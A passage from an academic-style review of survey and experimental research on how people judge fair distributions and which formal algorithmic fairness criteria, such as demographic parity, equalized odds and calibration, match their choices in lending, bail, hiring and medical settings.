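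A second group of applicants read about tastes. Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either. A third group read about beliefs: Jones thinks that a grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of the vitamin and an avocado none, Smith thinks that each contains 50, and nobody knows the truth. The percentages choosing each division were:

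| Division | Need (163 people) | Taste (122) | Belief (145) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each fruit to each man | 8 | 9 | 34 |
| Jones 6 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Jones 8 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 82 | 28 | 51 |
| Jones 9 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| Jones 12 grapefruit, Smith the avocados | 2 | 35 | 7 |

In the need version, each man gets 800 milligrams of the vitamin if Jones receives eight grapefruit. Giving Jones all 12 would raise the total from 1,600 milligrams to 1,800, but almost nobody chose that. When the same numbers described the men's tastes instead of their needs, giving Jones all 12 was the most popular answer.

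Poor arithmetic explains little of this, because the form showed how much of the vitamin each division would provide. Economists and graduate students in economics also gave almost identical answers to the need version. A need and a taste are different facts about a person, and many people think they justify different claims, so this is not merely an effect of wording.

The result is a problem for any formula that uses only the numbers. A bundle of $x$ grapefruit and $y$ avocados gives Jones a benefit of $100x$ and Smith a benefit of $50x + 50y$, whether the benefit is vitamins or enjoyment. A rule that takes only these functions and the available fruit as inputs must choose the same division in both cases. Yaari and Bar-Hillel worked through nine rules from economics and philosophy, and all nine do this. Someone could add a label for "need" or "taste", but they reply that real claims rarely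 fit one label. Their example is a sculptor who requires very expensive materials, which might be a need, a taste or a matter of productivity. A lender has a similar problem if its files record that an applicant works part-time but not whether she chose to.

Most people also meet needs equally only if the total doesn't fall too far. When Smith's body absorbed only 20 milligrams per fruit, 82% of a new group still chose equal amounts of the vitamin, although the total was then 800 milligrams instead of a possible 1,440. When he absorbed only 9.1 milligrams, equality meant about 200 milligrams each, or 400 in total instead of a possible 1,309, and support fell to 38%. So most people accepted a loss of 11% or 44% of the total for equality, but not a loss of 69%. That looks like a sensible compromise between need and efficiency. Yaari and Bar-Hillel also point out that Jones's share keeps shrinking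 although nothing about him has changed.

Of the popular answers, the one to the belief version looks most like a mistake. The fruit contains the same amount for both men, whatever they believe, so 800 milligrams by Jones's reckoning and 800 by Smith's are not equal amounts of anything. Yet more than half of a group of 44 economists and graduate students, who had several weeks to think, also chose this division. Both men would think themselves better off under it than if everything were halved. Yaari and Bar-Hillel removed that advantage in a further problem about an estate worth $1,000. One heir is convinced that it is worth $1,200 and the other that it is worth $800, and neither will ever learn what the other received. Of 62 people, 52% gave each heir $500, while 48% divided the money $600–$400 so that each would believe he had received half. This result makes it hard to call either answer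 a mistake.

Konow (2003) reviews such studies in *Which Is the Fairest One of All?* and takes these shifts as evidence that people hold several principles, including need, desert and efficiency, and that how much each one counts depends on the context. On that view, the answers to the fruit problems don't reveal confusion. A separate objection is that popular opinion can't settle what is just. In *Empirical Social Choice*, Gaertner and Schokkaert (2012) defend questionnaire studies more modestly, as evidence of which norms people accept. Yaari and Bar-Hillel likewise allow that a good theory may eventually overrule some of the judgements used to test it.

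### Which distribution is more unequal

Anyone who wants to measure unfairness with a number also has to decide what makes one distribution more unequal than another. The Gini index is the most widely used measure of income inequality. Like most alternatives, it satisfies the principle of transfers, under which inequality falls when money moves from a richer person to a poorer one without reversing their order.

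Amiel and Cowell (1999), in *Thinking about Inequality*, examined whether the public shares such assumptions. Their first questionnaire went to 1,108 students in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany, and Jancewicz, in *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*, repeated it with 132 students in Poland. The students compared the incomes (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) with (1, 5, 6, 10, 13). In the second list, the middle person has given one unit to the second poorest, and the other incomes are unchanged. Only 35% of the original sample thought that the second list was less unequal. When the questionnaire described such a transfer in words, 60% agreed that it reduced inequality. The Polish figures were 38% and 55%.

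Wording clearly matters here, and Jancewicz's results suggest that neither percentage measures a settled view. In Poland, 23% agreed with the principle both times, compared with about 21% expected if the two answers were unrelated. She interviewed ten of the students, mostly people whose answers conflicted. Most hadn't noticed that the numbers showed a transfer. Several disliked the second list because it broke up the even gaps of the first and left the poorest person further behind. When they read the principle in words, they pictured the obvious cases, and a poor person giving to someone even poorer did not appeal to them. One student said that the principle seemed fair "except in the case here".

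Other answers were plain mistakes. Jancewicz's students compared the incomes (5, 8, 10) with a list that doubled every income, (10, 16, 20), and with one that added five to each, (10, 13, 15). About a quarter said inequality stayed the same in both cases, which implies that the two new lists are equally unequal. But when interviewees who had answered this way ranked all three lists together, most gave them different levels of inequality. Some had also used "the same" to mean "I don't know".

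But many students were consistent and disagreed with each other. In the original sample, 37% judged inequality by ratios, so doubling every amount leaves it unchanged, and 17% judged it by absolute gaps, so adding the same sum to every amount leaves it unchanged. The same choice arises in measuring how far a lender falls short of demographic parity. Approval rates of 10% and 5% are five points apart, and so are rates of 50% and 45%. But the lower rate is 50% of the higher one in the first pair and 90% in the second, so the four-fifths rule would flag only the first pair.

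In *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?*, Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) tested whether people who reject the principle of transfers hold some other principle. Suppose four people have incomes of 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the person with 5 gives one unit to the person with 2. Those two are now closer together, but the poorest has fallen further behind the next poorest, and the richest has given nothing. Someone could coherently hold that a transfer reduces inequality only if everyone poorer than the recipient gains at least as much as the recipient, and everyone richer than the donor gives at least as much as the donor. Under that rule, a transfer between just two people reduces inequality only if it goes from the richest to the poorest.

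Their sample of 1,028 people was designed to represent the French adult population. Each person compared 40 pairs of distributions and also answered four test questions, in which one of the two distributions was perfectly equal. Only 448 people got all four right. The share of answers that called the distribution after the transfer less unequal was:

| Transfer | Everyone | People who passed the test |
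|---|---|---|
| Richest to poorest | 45% | 67% |
| Between two people who are neither richest nor poorest | 32% | under 40% |
| All transfers | 38% | 52% |

Misunderstanding therefore accounts for some of the resistance, but probably not all of it. Among people who understood the task, the difference between the first two rows roughly doubles, from 13 points to more than 27, whereas it should shrink if misunderstanding were the only cause. This is good evidence that many people care about who is left out of a transfer. In five earlier student studies that Aymeric and Magdalou compare, between 54% and 80% accepted a transfer from the richest to the poorest, while between 33% and 58% accepted one from the middle person to the next poorest. Outright rejection is rarer than the low acceptance rates suggest. In the French sample, people judged the two distributions equally unequal in 42% of answers,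 and judged that the transfer had made matters worse in only 20%.

Aymeric and Magdalou also estimated how much weight each person gave to incomes at different ranks. The median participant's weights were close to those in the Gini index, but the index described most individuals poorly.

### Desert and the mix of ideals

In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Cappelen, Hole and colleagues studied how people divide money they helped to produce. In the fruit problems, by contrast, nobody had earned anything, and the income problems didn't say how people got their incomes. The researchers gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each, about $50. Each student could invest up to 200 kroner in each of two games, and investments doubled or quadrupled at random. In each game, the student then proposed how to divide the joint proceeds with an anonymous partner,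 and one randomly chosen proposal determined the payment.

Suppose one player invests 200 kroner, which quadruples to 800, and the other invests 100, which doubles to 200. They have 1,000 kroner to divide.

| Ideal | Fair division | Larger investor | Smaller investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | equal shares | 500 | 500 |
| Liberal egalitarian | in proportion to investment | 667 | 333 |
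| Libertarian | each keeps what he or she produced | 800 | 200 |

Liberal egalitarians think people should be rewarded for choosing to invest, but not for the luck of a high return. Konow had already proposed the same rule, calling it the accountability principle.

Self-interest makes these ideals hard to observe. In the model that Cappelen and his co-authors fitted, a player proposes to keep

$$y = m + \frac{\gamma}{\beta}X$$

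where $m$ is the share the player considers fair, $X$ is the total, $\gamma$ is the weight on money and $\beta$ is the weight on fairness. A selfish egalitarian and a scrupulous libertarian may therefore propose the same division. Average offers don't help, because under every ideal the two fair offers in a pair average half of the total. In the example, two libertarians would offer 200 and 800 kroner, and two liberal egalitarians would offer 333 and 667. Only the way in which offers vary with investments and returns can distinguish the ideals.

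From that variation, Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 43.5% of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians. The estimate depends on the model, since 75 of the 96 students offered less than any of the ideals required and so could not be classified individually. But dropping any of the three ideals made the model fit much worse. If a small group of business students is this divided, a single criterion is unlikely to match the judgements of a whole population. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) found that the view that merit justifies inequality but luck does not is most common in Western countries, and that the egalitarian and libertarian views have substantial support in many others.

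Starmans, Sheskin and Bloom (2017) argue in *Why People Prefer Unequal Societies* that people object to unfairness, not to inequality itself, and that when fairness and equality conflict, they prefer a fair but unequal distribution. The Norwegian students who took account of investment or production, an estimated 56.5%, fit this well. The strict egalitarians seem not to, but the experiment's design makes this uncertain. Nearly all the students invested their full 300 kroner, putting 200 into one game and 100 into the other. A student whose partner had invested only 100 could reasonably guess that the partner had put 200 into the other game, and might have split the money equally for that reason. Preferring fair inequality also doesn't settle which inequalities are fair, and the egalitarians, libertarians and believers in merit disagree about this.

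Some of that disagreement may come from mistakes about probability after all. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden (2022), in *Fairness and limited information*, had third parties divide two workers' earnings, which depended on both performance and luck. When the third parties knew how much of the earnings came from performance and how much from luck, a large majority rewarded performance. When they saw only the earnings, they had to infer performance and disagreed much more.

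Suppose one worker earned 80 and the other 20. A believer in merit who ignores the earnings as evidence will keep assuming that the two performed equally well and give each 50, as an egalitarian would. Another believer in merit may neglect the base rates, here what she knows about how performance varies among workers in general. She will treat the earnings as a direct measure of performance and leave them at 80 and 20, as a libertarian would. Correct reasoning usually leads to a split somewhere in between. The researchers estimated that most people in their experiment believed in merit but did not update their beliefs correctly. Someone who neglects base rates, as Kahneman and Tversky found people do in their problem about engineers and lawyers, can therefore be mistaken for a libertarian.

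### Equal chances and equal results

People can divide fruit and money in any proportion, but many decisions concern something that cannot be divided. Suppose a lender can afford one more loan, and Ann from group A and Ben from group B are equally good applicants. If the lender tosses a coin, Ann and Ben have equal chances but unequal results. The lender can give them equal results only by refusing both.

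If the lender's bank instead tosses a coin to decide whether to fund two loans or none, Ann and Ben each still have a one-in-two chance of a loan, but either both will get one or neither will.

| What the toss decides | Heads | Tails | Ann's chance | Ben's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the single loan | Ann | Ben | 50% | 50% |
| Whether both get a loan or neither does | both | neither | 50% | 50% |

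The average number of loans is one in both cases, and demographic parity, applied to expected rates, holds in both. A criterion of this kind compares Ann's chance of a loan with Ben's and doesn't account for any correlation between their outcomes. The cases differ only in the probability that exactly one applicant gets a loan, which is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Equal opportunity doesn't distinguish the cases either, because both applicants are good borrowers and it therefore compares the same two chances.

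Checking the results afterwards would reveal the difference, but it would not distinguish a toss from favouritism. If Ann wins the toss for the single loan, the records show an approval rate of 100% in group A and 0% in group B, just as they would if the loan officer had given her the loan because they were friends. With thousands of applicants and a separate draw for each, actual rates come close to expected ones, so the choice between the two tests matters less for groups, though it still matters to each applicant whether she had a real chance.

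In *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996) asked people to choose between equal access and saving more lives. In their scenario, a government has a fixed budget to screen people at low risk of colon cancer. It can prevent 1,000 deaths by offering all of them a cheap test, or 1,100 by offering half of them a better one. Among prospective jurors, 56% chose the cheap test for everyone, as did 53% of medical ethicists and 41% of experts in medical decision-making.

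Most of those who chose the cheap test justified it by equity, which suggests they had not simply overlooked the extra 100 lives. Many people with medical training shared the preference. In *Attitudes on cost-effectiveness and equity*, Li, Wong and colleagues later put the same scenario to 881 people at medical institutions around Boston, and 36% of medical students, 44% of doctors in specialist training and 53% of practising physicians chose equal access. A formula can also include aversion to health inequality as a quantity, and Slejko, Ricci and colleagues estimated one for that purpose in *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States*.

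The wording of a question can change how many people reject a principle without changing the majority view. *Treatment costs and priority setting in health care* describes a 1995 Australian survey in which 81.4% of respondents rejected giving patients who are cheap to treat priority over patients who are expensive to treat. When the wording was changed to giving the cheaper patients only "some priority", 70% still rejected it.

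A more serious gap in the screening scenario is that it doesn't explain how the government would choose which half gets the better test. A lottery would make everyone's chance of being saved a tenth higher than with the cheap test, so choosing the cheap test would mean turning down a better prospect for every person to avoid unequal access afterwards. But if one region or social class got the better test, the other half would have no chance, and people could object to that without being especially attached to equal results. Some of the Boston respondents worried about this and asked how anyone could select half of a population fairly. The majorities for equal access may therefore include both people who dislike unequal results and people who would have accepted a lottery but didn't expect one. Demographic parity could not distinguish between these two views, since testing everyone and testing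 a random half both give every group the same expected rate.

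## Which formal criterion people's choices match

People can object to algorithms exactly when a particular rate differs between groups, even if they never calculate that rate. Researchers test for this by showing people algorithms with known statistics and inferring a formal criterion from their choices. People's choices best matched demographic parity in one study, equalized odds in another and equal accuracy in a third. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers asked, which options they offered and what information they showed.

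### Twenty comparisons of two algorithms

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) ran the most elaborate of these tests in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*. One hundred people judged predictions of crime and 100 judged predictions of skin cancer. In the crime version, each participant saw ten imaginary defendants, with colours showing their sex and race, along with what each defendant later did and what two algorithms had predicted. Participants chose the algorithm they thought more discriminatory and typed a reason. The two algorithms were always equally accurate overall, so participants could not choose between them on that basis. After at most 20 such choices, a program estimated which of four criteria best fitted each participant's answers.

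The four candidate criteria were demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates and equal false discovery rates. The false discovery rate is 100% minus precision, so equal false discovery rates are the same as predictive parity. Before the experiment, the researchers registered their predictions that equal false negative or false positive rates would best match people's choices for crime, and equal accuracy for cancer.

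The program begins by giving each criterion a probability of one quarter. For each algorithm, it works out the rate that a criterion compares, such as the share of each group labelled high risk, and condenses the inequality between groups into one number:

$$E = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{G}\left[\left(\frac{b_G}{\mu}\right)^2 - 1\right]$$

Here $b_G$ is the rate in group $G$, $\mu$ is the average of these rates, and $N$ is the number of groups. Equal rates give $E = 0$. The program then assumes that someone who follows criterion $h$ will call algorithm 1 the more discriminatory with probability

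$$P(1 \mid h) = \frac{e^{E_1}}{e^{E_1} + e^{E_2}}$$

A more unequal algorithm is therefore more likely to attract the complaint, but never certain to.

Suppose four of five men and two of five women reoffend. Each algorithm makes four mistakes.

| | Men labelled high risk | Women labelled high risk | Male reoffenders missed | Female reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
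| Algorithm 2 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 |

Algorithm 1 violates demographic parity ($E = 0.125$) but has equal false negative rates. Algorithm 2 satisfies demographic parity but has very unequal false negative rates ($E = 0.5$). By the formula, a participant who believes in demographic parity picks algorithm 1 in 53% of cases, and one who believes in equal false negative rates picks it in 38%. If the participant picks algorithm 1, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the first belief against the second by 0.53/0.38, or about 1.4. One such answer is weak evidence, but 20 would multiply the odds by about 900.

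The program also chooses which of 9,262 possible comparisons to show next. It picks the one expected to make the probabilities most uneven, as measured by the sum of their squares. That sum is 0.25 when all four criteria are equally likely and 1 when one is certain. In simulations, it took at least 600 rounds to identify a criterion when comparisons were in random order, and about 20 when the program chose them.

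Srivastava and her co-authors counted a participant as matched if one criterion reached a probability above 80%.

| Scenario | Demographic parity | Equal accuracy | Predictive parity | Equal false negative rates | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 80% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 14% |
| Skin cancer | 73% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Both registered predictions failed. Careless clicking doesn't explain the result, because simulated participants who answered at random did not often match demographic parity.

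The researchers then repeated the test with 50 people, removing demographic parity from the candidate criteria and adding equal false positive rates and equal false omission rates (how often a reassuring prediction turns out wrong). This time, 50% of participants matched none of the criteria for crime and 52% matched none for cancer. Srivastava and colleagues take this as further support for demographic parity, since people who follow it would have had no criterion left to match. That is reasonable, but the second run also used a different screen and five candidates instead of four. Its most useful result is the second choice it shows for crime, where 32% matched equal false positive rates, which protect people from being wrongly labelled future criminals.

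### Whether demographic parity is just the easiest thing to see

Anyone can check demographic parity on such a screen by counting the labels an algorithm assigns, without looking at what people went on to do. The other criteria require comparing two rows of symbols and, for most of them, dividing by the right subset, which is where people most often go wrong with conditional rates. Ten people of two sexes and two races also leave only two or three in each combination, so there may be only one person, or no one, from whom to calculate the false negative rate for Black women. A participant who cared about wrongful labels might well have judged by the label counts instead. One typical explanation from someone matched to demographic parity, "It expected only black females to reoffend," could express a principle or just describe the most visible pattern.

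Srivastava and colleagues tried to answer this objection by testing 20 people with a screen that showed the rates for all four criteria. Participants used drop-down menus to select the rate and the characteristic on which they thought the algorithm discriminated. Demographic parity matched the answers of 17 participants for crime but only 9 for cancer. The paper counts both as majorities, although 9 of 20 is less than half. The fall in the cancer figure from the original 73% to 45% is also larger than chance would easily produce, so ease of counting probably accounts for part of the original result.

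The crime result held up much better in the test. However, people who are shown rates already calculated may not understand what they mean, and Saha's study suggests that many would not. Someone who sees four rates and understands only one will probably use that one.

The wording of the question may also have made answers that match demographic parity more likely. The researchers asked participants which algorithm was more "discriminatory", a word that suggests treating groups differently. Participants might have answered otherwise if asked which algorithm was less fair.

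### Wrongful denials of bail

Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*, asked about fairness and bias separately. They recruited 502 people online and told them that a city was considering a model to decide who gets bail. Each person compared two models, and each model treated Black and white defendants equally in one respect and unequally in another. The respects were accuracy, the chance of getting bail, the rate of wrongful denials and whether the model used race. Bar charts showed the percentages, many of them taken from ProPublica's COMPAS data. One of the pairs looked like this:

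| | Wrongly denied bail, by race | Accuracy, by race |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wrongful denials | 35% and 35% | 79% and 53% |
| Equal accuracy | 45% and 24% | 61% and 61% |

Harrison and her co-authors randomly varied which race did worse. When white defendants did worse, 54% of participants preferred equal wrongful denials and 15% preferred equal accuracy. When Black defendants did worse, 57% preferred equal wrongful denials and 18% preferred equal accuracy. The remaining participants were unsure.

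The researchers call a wrongful denial a false positive, because the model wrongly predicted that the defendant won't appear in court. In the loan example, the same mistake would be refusing a good borrower. Equal wrongful denials therefore correspond to equal opportunity when the favourable decision counts as selection.

Some participants may have preferred the model with equal wrongful denials partly because it made fewer mistakes overall. Its accuracy was 79% for one group and 53% for the other, which averages 66% if the groups are of similar size, while the other model's accuracy was 61% for everyone.

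The result that directly conflicts with Srivastava's comes from another comparison, between equal wrongful denials and equal chances of bail (demographic parity). When white defendants did worse, 47% preferred equal wrongful denials and 16% preferred equal chances. When Black defendants did worse, participants showed no reliable preference. With about 40 people for each version, Harrison and colleagues could not show that the race of the disadvantaged group caused the change. They suggest that the two studies' results may differ because the studies displayed the statistics differently. Harrison's participants saw a bar labelled as the share of defendants mistakenly denied bail, which made the injustice plain, while Srivastava's had to work it out from ten coloured figures.

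Neither model reached Srivastava's 80% in any of the choices between two bail models. In nine of the twelve versions, participants showed no reliable preference, and at least 24% favoured each model. A developer who followed the majority would still leave many people dissatisfied.

The ratings also show that "unbiased" and "fair" mean different things to many people. Thirty-nine percent of participants rated at least one model as no more than somewhat biased and no more than somewhat fair. One of them called a model unbiased because it wrongly denied bail to 35% of each race, but considered 35% a high error rate. Criteria that require equal rates don't address this complaint, because an error rate of 35% for each race satisfies them as well as 5% for each.

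### Dividing a loan

In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked about individual applicants instead of groups. In their scenario, a loan officer has $50,000, and two applicants who differ only in their repayment rates each want all of it. Two hundred Americans rated how fair three decisions were on a scale from 1 to 9: giving all the money to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, splitting it equally, and dividing it in proportion to the repayment rates.

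| Repayment rates | Proportional division |
|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,190 and $23,810 |
| 70% and 40% | $31,818 and $18,182 |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 and $5,000 |
| 100% and 20% | $41,667 and $8,333 |

People rated the proportional division above the equal split for every pair of rates. They also rated it above giving everything to the better applicant for the first two pairs, but there was no reliable difference for the last two.

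The proportional division splits the money almost evenly when the applicants are similar and gives nearly all of it to the better one when they are far apart. It would therefore do well even among people who don't care about proportion itself and feel only that similar applicants should get similar sums and that a very risky one should get little.

The proportional rule is a way for a lender to divide money, whereas calibration is a condition on scores. Saxena and colleagues nevertheless call the rule "calibrated fairness", and Srivastava and colleagues describe it as similar in essence to calibration. The rule is closer to that of the Norwegian students who divided their joint proceeds in proportion to what each had invested. The experiment therefore gives no evidence for or against any of the group criteria.

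Race can change people's verdicts even when the repayment rates stay the same. In a second experiment, 1,800 people also learned whether each applicant was Black or white. Overall, they still preferred the proportional division. For the two widest gaps in repayment rates, they rated giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate above an equal split, but only when that applicant was Black. No formula that takes only repayment rates as inputs can reproduce this difference.

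### Criteria explained in interviews

If people favour demographic parity because they misunderstand the alternatives, explaining those alternatives carefully should change their answers. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) spent about 90 minutes with each of 12 people, eight social work students and four parents. They discussed an algorithm that labels children as at high or low risk of maltreatment, much like a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in 2016 to help staff screen calls to its child abuse hotline.

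The interviewers explained three criteria, two of them with diagrams, and asked participants whether a fair algorithm must meet each one. They repeated the question for five characteristics, including the child's age and the family's race, which produced 60 answers per criterion. Participants could endorse more than one criterion. They endorsed equalized odds 40 times, demographic parity 26 times, and leaving the characteristic out of the model 25 times.

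For each characteristic, eight of the 12 participants endorsed equalized odds, so its lead rests on the views of very few people. Support for demographic parity varied much more by characteristic. Seven wanted it for the child's sex and six for the family's race, but only three for the child's age. Many participants thought age was a real sign of risk because very young children can't yet talk. This suggests that people stop wanting equal selection rates when they see a good reason for base rates to differ.

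Cheng and colleagues found that support for equalized odds had limits. Many participants would accept unequal accuracy between groups if the alternative was lower accuracy overall. Treating equalized odds as a strict mathematical constraint would therefore misrepresent the preferences even of people who endorsed it.

### When people distrust the record of who qualifies

Equal opportunity and equalized odds both require a record of who is qualified. Srivastava's participants could see what every defendant had done, but employers rarely learn how the candidates they rejected would have performed. In *It's the most fair thing to do*, Sarkar and Liem (2024) therefore used an earlier selection committee's judgement as the record when they interviewed 17 people in the Netherlands who work on hiring or diversity. Equal opportunity then means that the employer selects men and women at the same rate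 among the candidates the earlier committee would have chosen.

Most of the professionals rated this 1 or 2 out of 5 for fairness. Several said that it would copy the committee's bias, and others wanted to know the committee's reasons before giving a rating. They were mainly objecting to the committee's record, so their ratings are weak evidence of how they would judge equal opportunity if they trusted that record.

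Most of the professionals also called demographic parity unfair in practice, but for opposing reasons. In the example, 70 men and 30 women apply and 30% of each go on to the next round, which leaves 21 men and 9 women. Some objected to considering sex at all. Others complained that the men kept their majority and wanted a higher rate for women or a minimum number of women. A survey that recorded only whether people accept demographic parity would not distinguish the two groups.

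Participants generally rated calibration 3 or lower, and most found it confusing or illogical. Everyone understood individual fairness, the rule that similar people should receive similar treatment, and several liked it. But many said that two candidates are never really the same. Dwork and her co-authors had the same difficulty in choosing a measure of similarity.

Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, also had to use professional decisions in place of a true outcome. They studied a tool that predicts whether a donated kidney will be accepted for a given patient, and compared its predictions with the surgeons' decisions. Participants saw ten kidneys, each with ten possible recipients. They rated the tool's fairness from 1 to 7, first overall and then between age groups, sexes and races. The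 researchers analysed the answers of 75 people.

None of the participants chose a criterion. For each kidney, the researchers calculated how far the tool's results differed between two groups on six measures, and assumed that people's ratings reflect a weighted sum of the differences,

$$\psi = \beta_1\phi_1 + \beta_2\phi_2 + \dots + \beta_6\phi_6$$

where $\phi_1$ to $\phi_6$ are the differences and the weights $\beta_1$ to $\beta_6$ add up to 1. In this model, people see the tool as fair when $\psi$ is close to zero. The weights that best reproduced the ratings put equal accuracy first, at 0.45 for age, 0.48 for sex and 0.38 for race. Equal opportunity received almost no weight.

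The second finding means very little. Two of the six measures were the true positive rate and the share of accepted patients who the tool wrongly predicted would be refused. These always add up to 100%, so any difference between groups in one is matched by an equal and opposite difference in the other, and the two cancel out if the model gives them the same weight. The model therefore can't distinguish a participant who cares a great deal about these mistakes from one who doesn't care at all.

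The support for equal accuracy is also uncertain. People generally thought the tool reasonably fair, and the model fits high ratings best by giving weight to measures on which the groups hardly differ, such as accuracy. Someone who rated the tool highly because it seemed medically sensible would therefore look like a supporter of equal accuracy. This can't be the whole explanation, because the groups hardly differed in precision either, and precision received little weight. But Telukunta and colleagues also report that their method did not converge properly in simulations if it started from equal weights, which is another reason for caution.

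### Four countries

Most of these samples were small and American. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States. Their stories about hiring, an art prize and staff awards closely resembled Saha's. They explained demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds under plainer names, along with a fourth rule that requires equal numbers, so that an employer hires as many women as men even if far more men apply.

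Participants answered eight comprehension questions, and the researchers kept only those who got at least four right. That left 1,533 of the 4,000.

| Country | Passed, out of 1,000 | Most frequent choice |
|---|---|---|
| China | 512 | Equalized odds, though it varied with the story |
| France | 241 | Equal numbers |
| Japan | 496 | Equal opportunity |
| United States | 284 | Equal opportunity |

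Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the French result reflects policies that aim for balanced numbers of men and women in employment. They add that equal numbers may have been the most common choice because it is the easiest rule to understand, or because people chose at random.

The comprehension test was lenient enough to make these last two explanations plausible. The first question had four possible answers. If all eight questions did, someone who guessed every answer would pass about 11% of the time. If everyone also either understood the rules or guessed, guessers would make up about two fifths of the French people who passed and a third of the Americans, but only about an eighth of the Chinese and Japanese. Some of the apparent difference between countries could therefore come from differences in understanding.

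Forcing people to pick one rule also makes them look more divided than they are. When participants rated each rule separately, they agreed on average that most of the rules suited each story. Their single choices were only moderately stable. The share who picked the same rule in all three stories ranged from 30% in the United States to 40% in Japan, compared with about 6% if they had chosen at random among four rules.

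The American result contradicts Srivastava's, since demographic parity was available but was not the most popular choice. The wording is one likely reason. The survey called equal opportunity "equal probability for qualified candidates", which sounds like ordinary selection on merit. Saha's study worded the same criterion as equal rejection of qualified people, and participants understood it least of the criteria tested. Sasaki and colleagues also cite Sengewald and colleagues' survey of 258 people in Germany, who viewed equalized odds favourably for recruitment.

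Political views may explain some of the variation within a country. *Laypeople’s Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports that people of all political leanings approve of fair algorithms and condemn those that favour historically privileged groups, but disagree about affirmative algorithms. In hiring, liberals rated affirmative algorithms as highly as fair ones, while conservatives rated them as unfair as discriminatory ones. Of Srivastava's participants, 74% were liberal and 19% conservative, which may have raised the share whose choices matched demographic parity. However, in the crime scenario, demographic parity matched the choices of 74% of the conservatives, compared with 80% of the liberals. With only about 20 conservatives, the comparison is weak, but it gives no sign that politics produced the main result.

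### Equal accuracy and infra-marginality

People's support for equal accuracy depends on what they know about the groups. The 85 people in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* otherwise favoured it, but many changed their minds when they learned that the groups performed differently. In one question, a cancer-detection model trained only on patients of race A is right 88% of the time, and one trained only on race B is right 78% of the time. Participants rated three versions of a joint system for fairness from 1 to 7:

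| Version | Accuracy for race A | Accuracy for race B |
|---|---|---|
| Raise B to A's level | 88% | 88% |
| Give both the average | 83% | 83% |
| Keep the difference | 88% | 78% |

In questions of this kind, keeping the difference received the highest average rating. It clearly beat the average, but its small lead over raising B to A's level might be due to chance. Even a tie between these two would be surprising, because raising B's accuracy helps patients of race B without harming those of race A. The researchers think that participants judged changes relative to the separate models. Participants may also have doubted that anyone could build the better system.

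The paper explains the preference in terms of infra-marginality. The margin is the cut-off at which a decision changes, and infra-marginal people are those some way from it. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of the cut-off, so it depends on how risk is spread within the group as well as on where the lender sets the cut-off.

Suppose a lender has perfectly calibrated scores and approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Groups C and D each have 100 applicants, 50 of whom would repay. In group C, half the applicants score 90% and half score 10%. In group D, half score 60% and half score 40%.

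| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 50 | 50 |
| Approved and would repay | 45 | 30 |
| Refused but would repay | 5 | 20 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |

The lender applies one cut-off to both groups, the base rates are equal, and demographic parity holds. Yet a good borrower from D is four times as likely to be refused as one from C. To equalise the error rates with these scores, the lender would have to make worse decisions about C, refusing some applicants who score 90% and approving some who score 10%, without helping anyone in D.

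The lender is sometimes responsible for such a difference. D's scores may cluster near 50% because its members' incomes are less predictable, or because the lender has collected little information about them. If the lender knew nothing about individuals in D, it could give everyone in D a score of 50% and still be calibrated. Collecting more data could spread the scores out and reduce the errors, and Hardt and his co-authors wanted equalized odds to create an incentive to do this.

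Participants seem to have been more willing to accept a gap in accuracy when a shortage of training data could not explain it. In some questions, they read that the researchers had 3 or 20 times as much training data for race A as for race B. If the system was also more accurate for A, participants' preference for keeping the difference was no longer statistically reliable. If it was less accurate for A despite the extra data, they reliably preferred keeping the difference in three of four comparisons.

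The sample makes it hard to generalize this result to the public. The researchers recruited through an electrical engineering and computer science department, student residences and online data science groups, and 52 of the 85 participants rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 5 or more out of 7. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 did not finish, and the researchers excluded others for careless or inconsistent answers.

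Srivastava and colleagues also asked people to choose between overall accuracy and equality, with these three algorithms:

| | Overall accuracy | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Intermediate | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Most equal | 86% | 86% | 86% |

As predicted, participants put more weight on accuracy when mistakes were more serious, favouring it more for skin cancer than for flu and more for prison sentences than for bail. But the most equal algorithm serves women worse than either alternative, so someone who cares a great deal about women's treatment has good reason to reject it. Only the choice between the most accurate algorithm and the intermediate one tests whether people will give up accuracy to help the worse-off group. Women gain one percentage point if the intermediate algorithm replaces the most accurate one, and men lose seven.

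### The studies side by side

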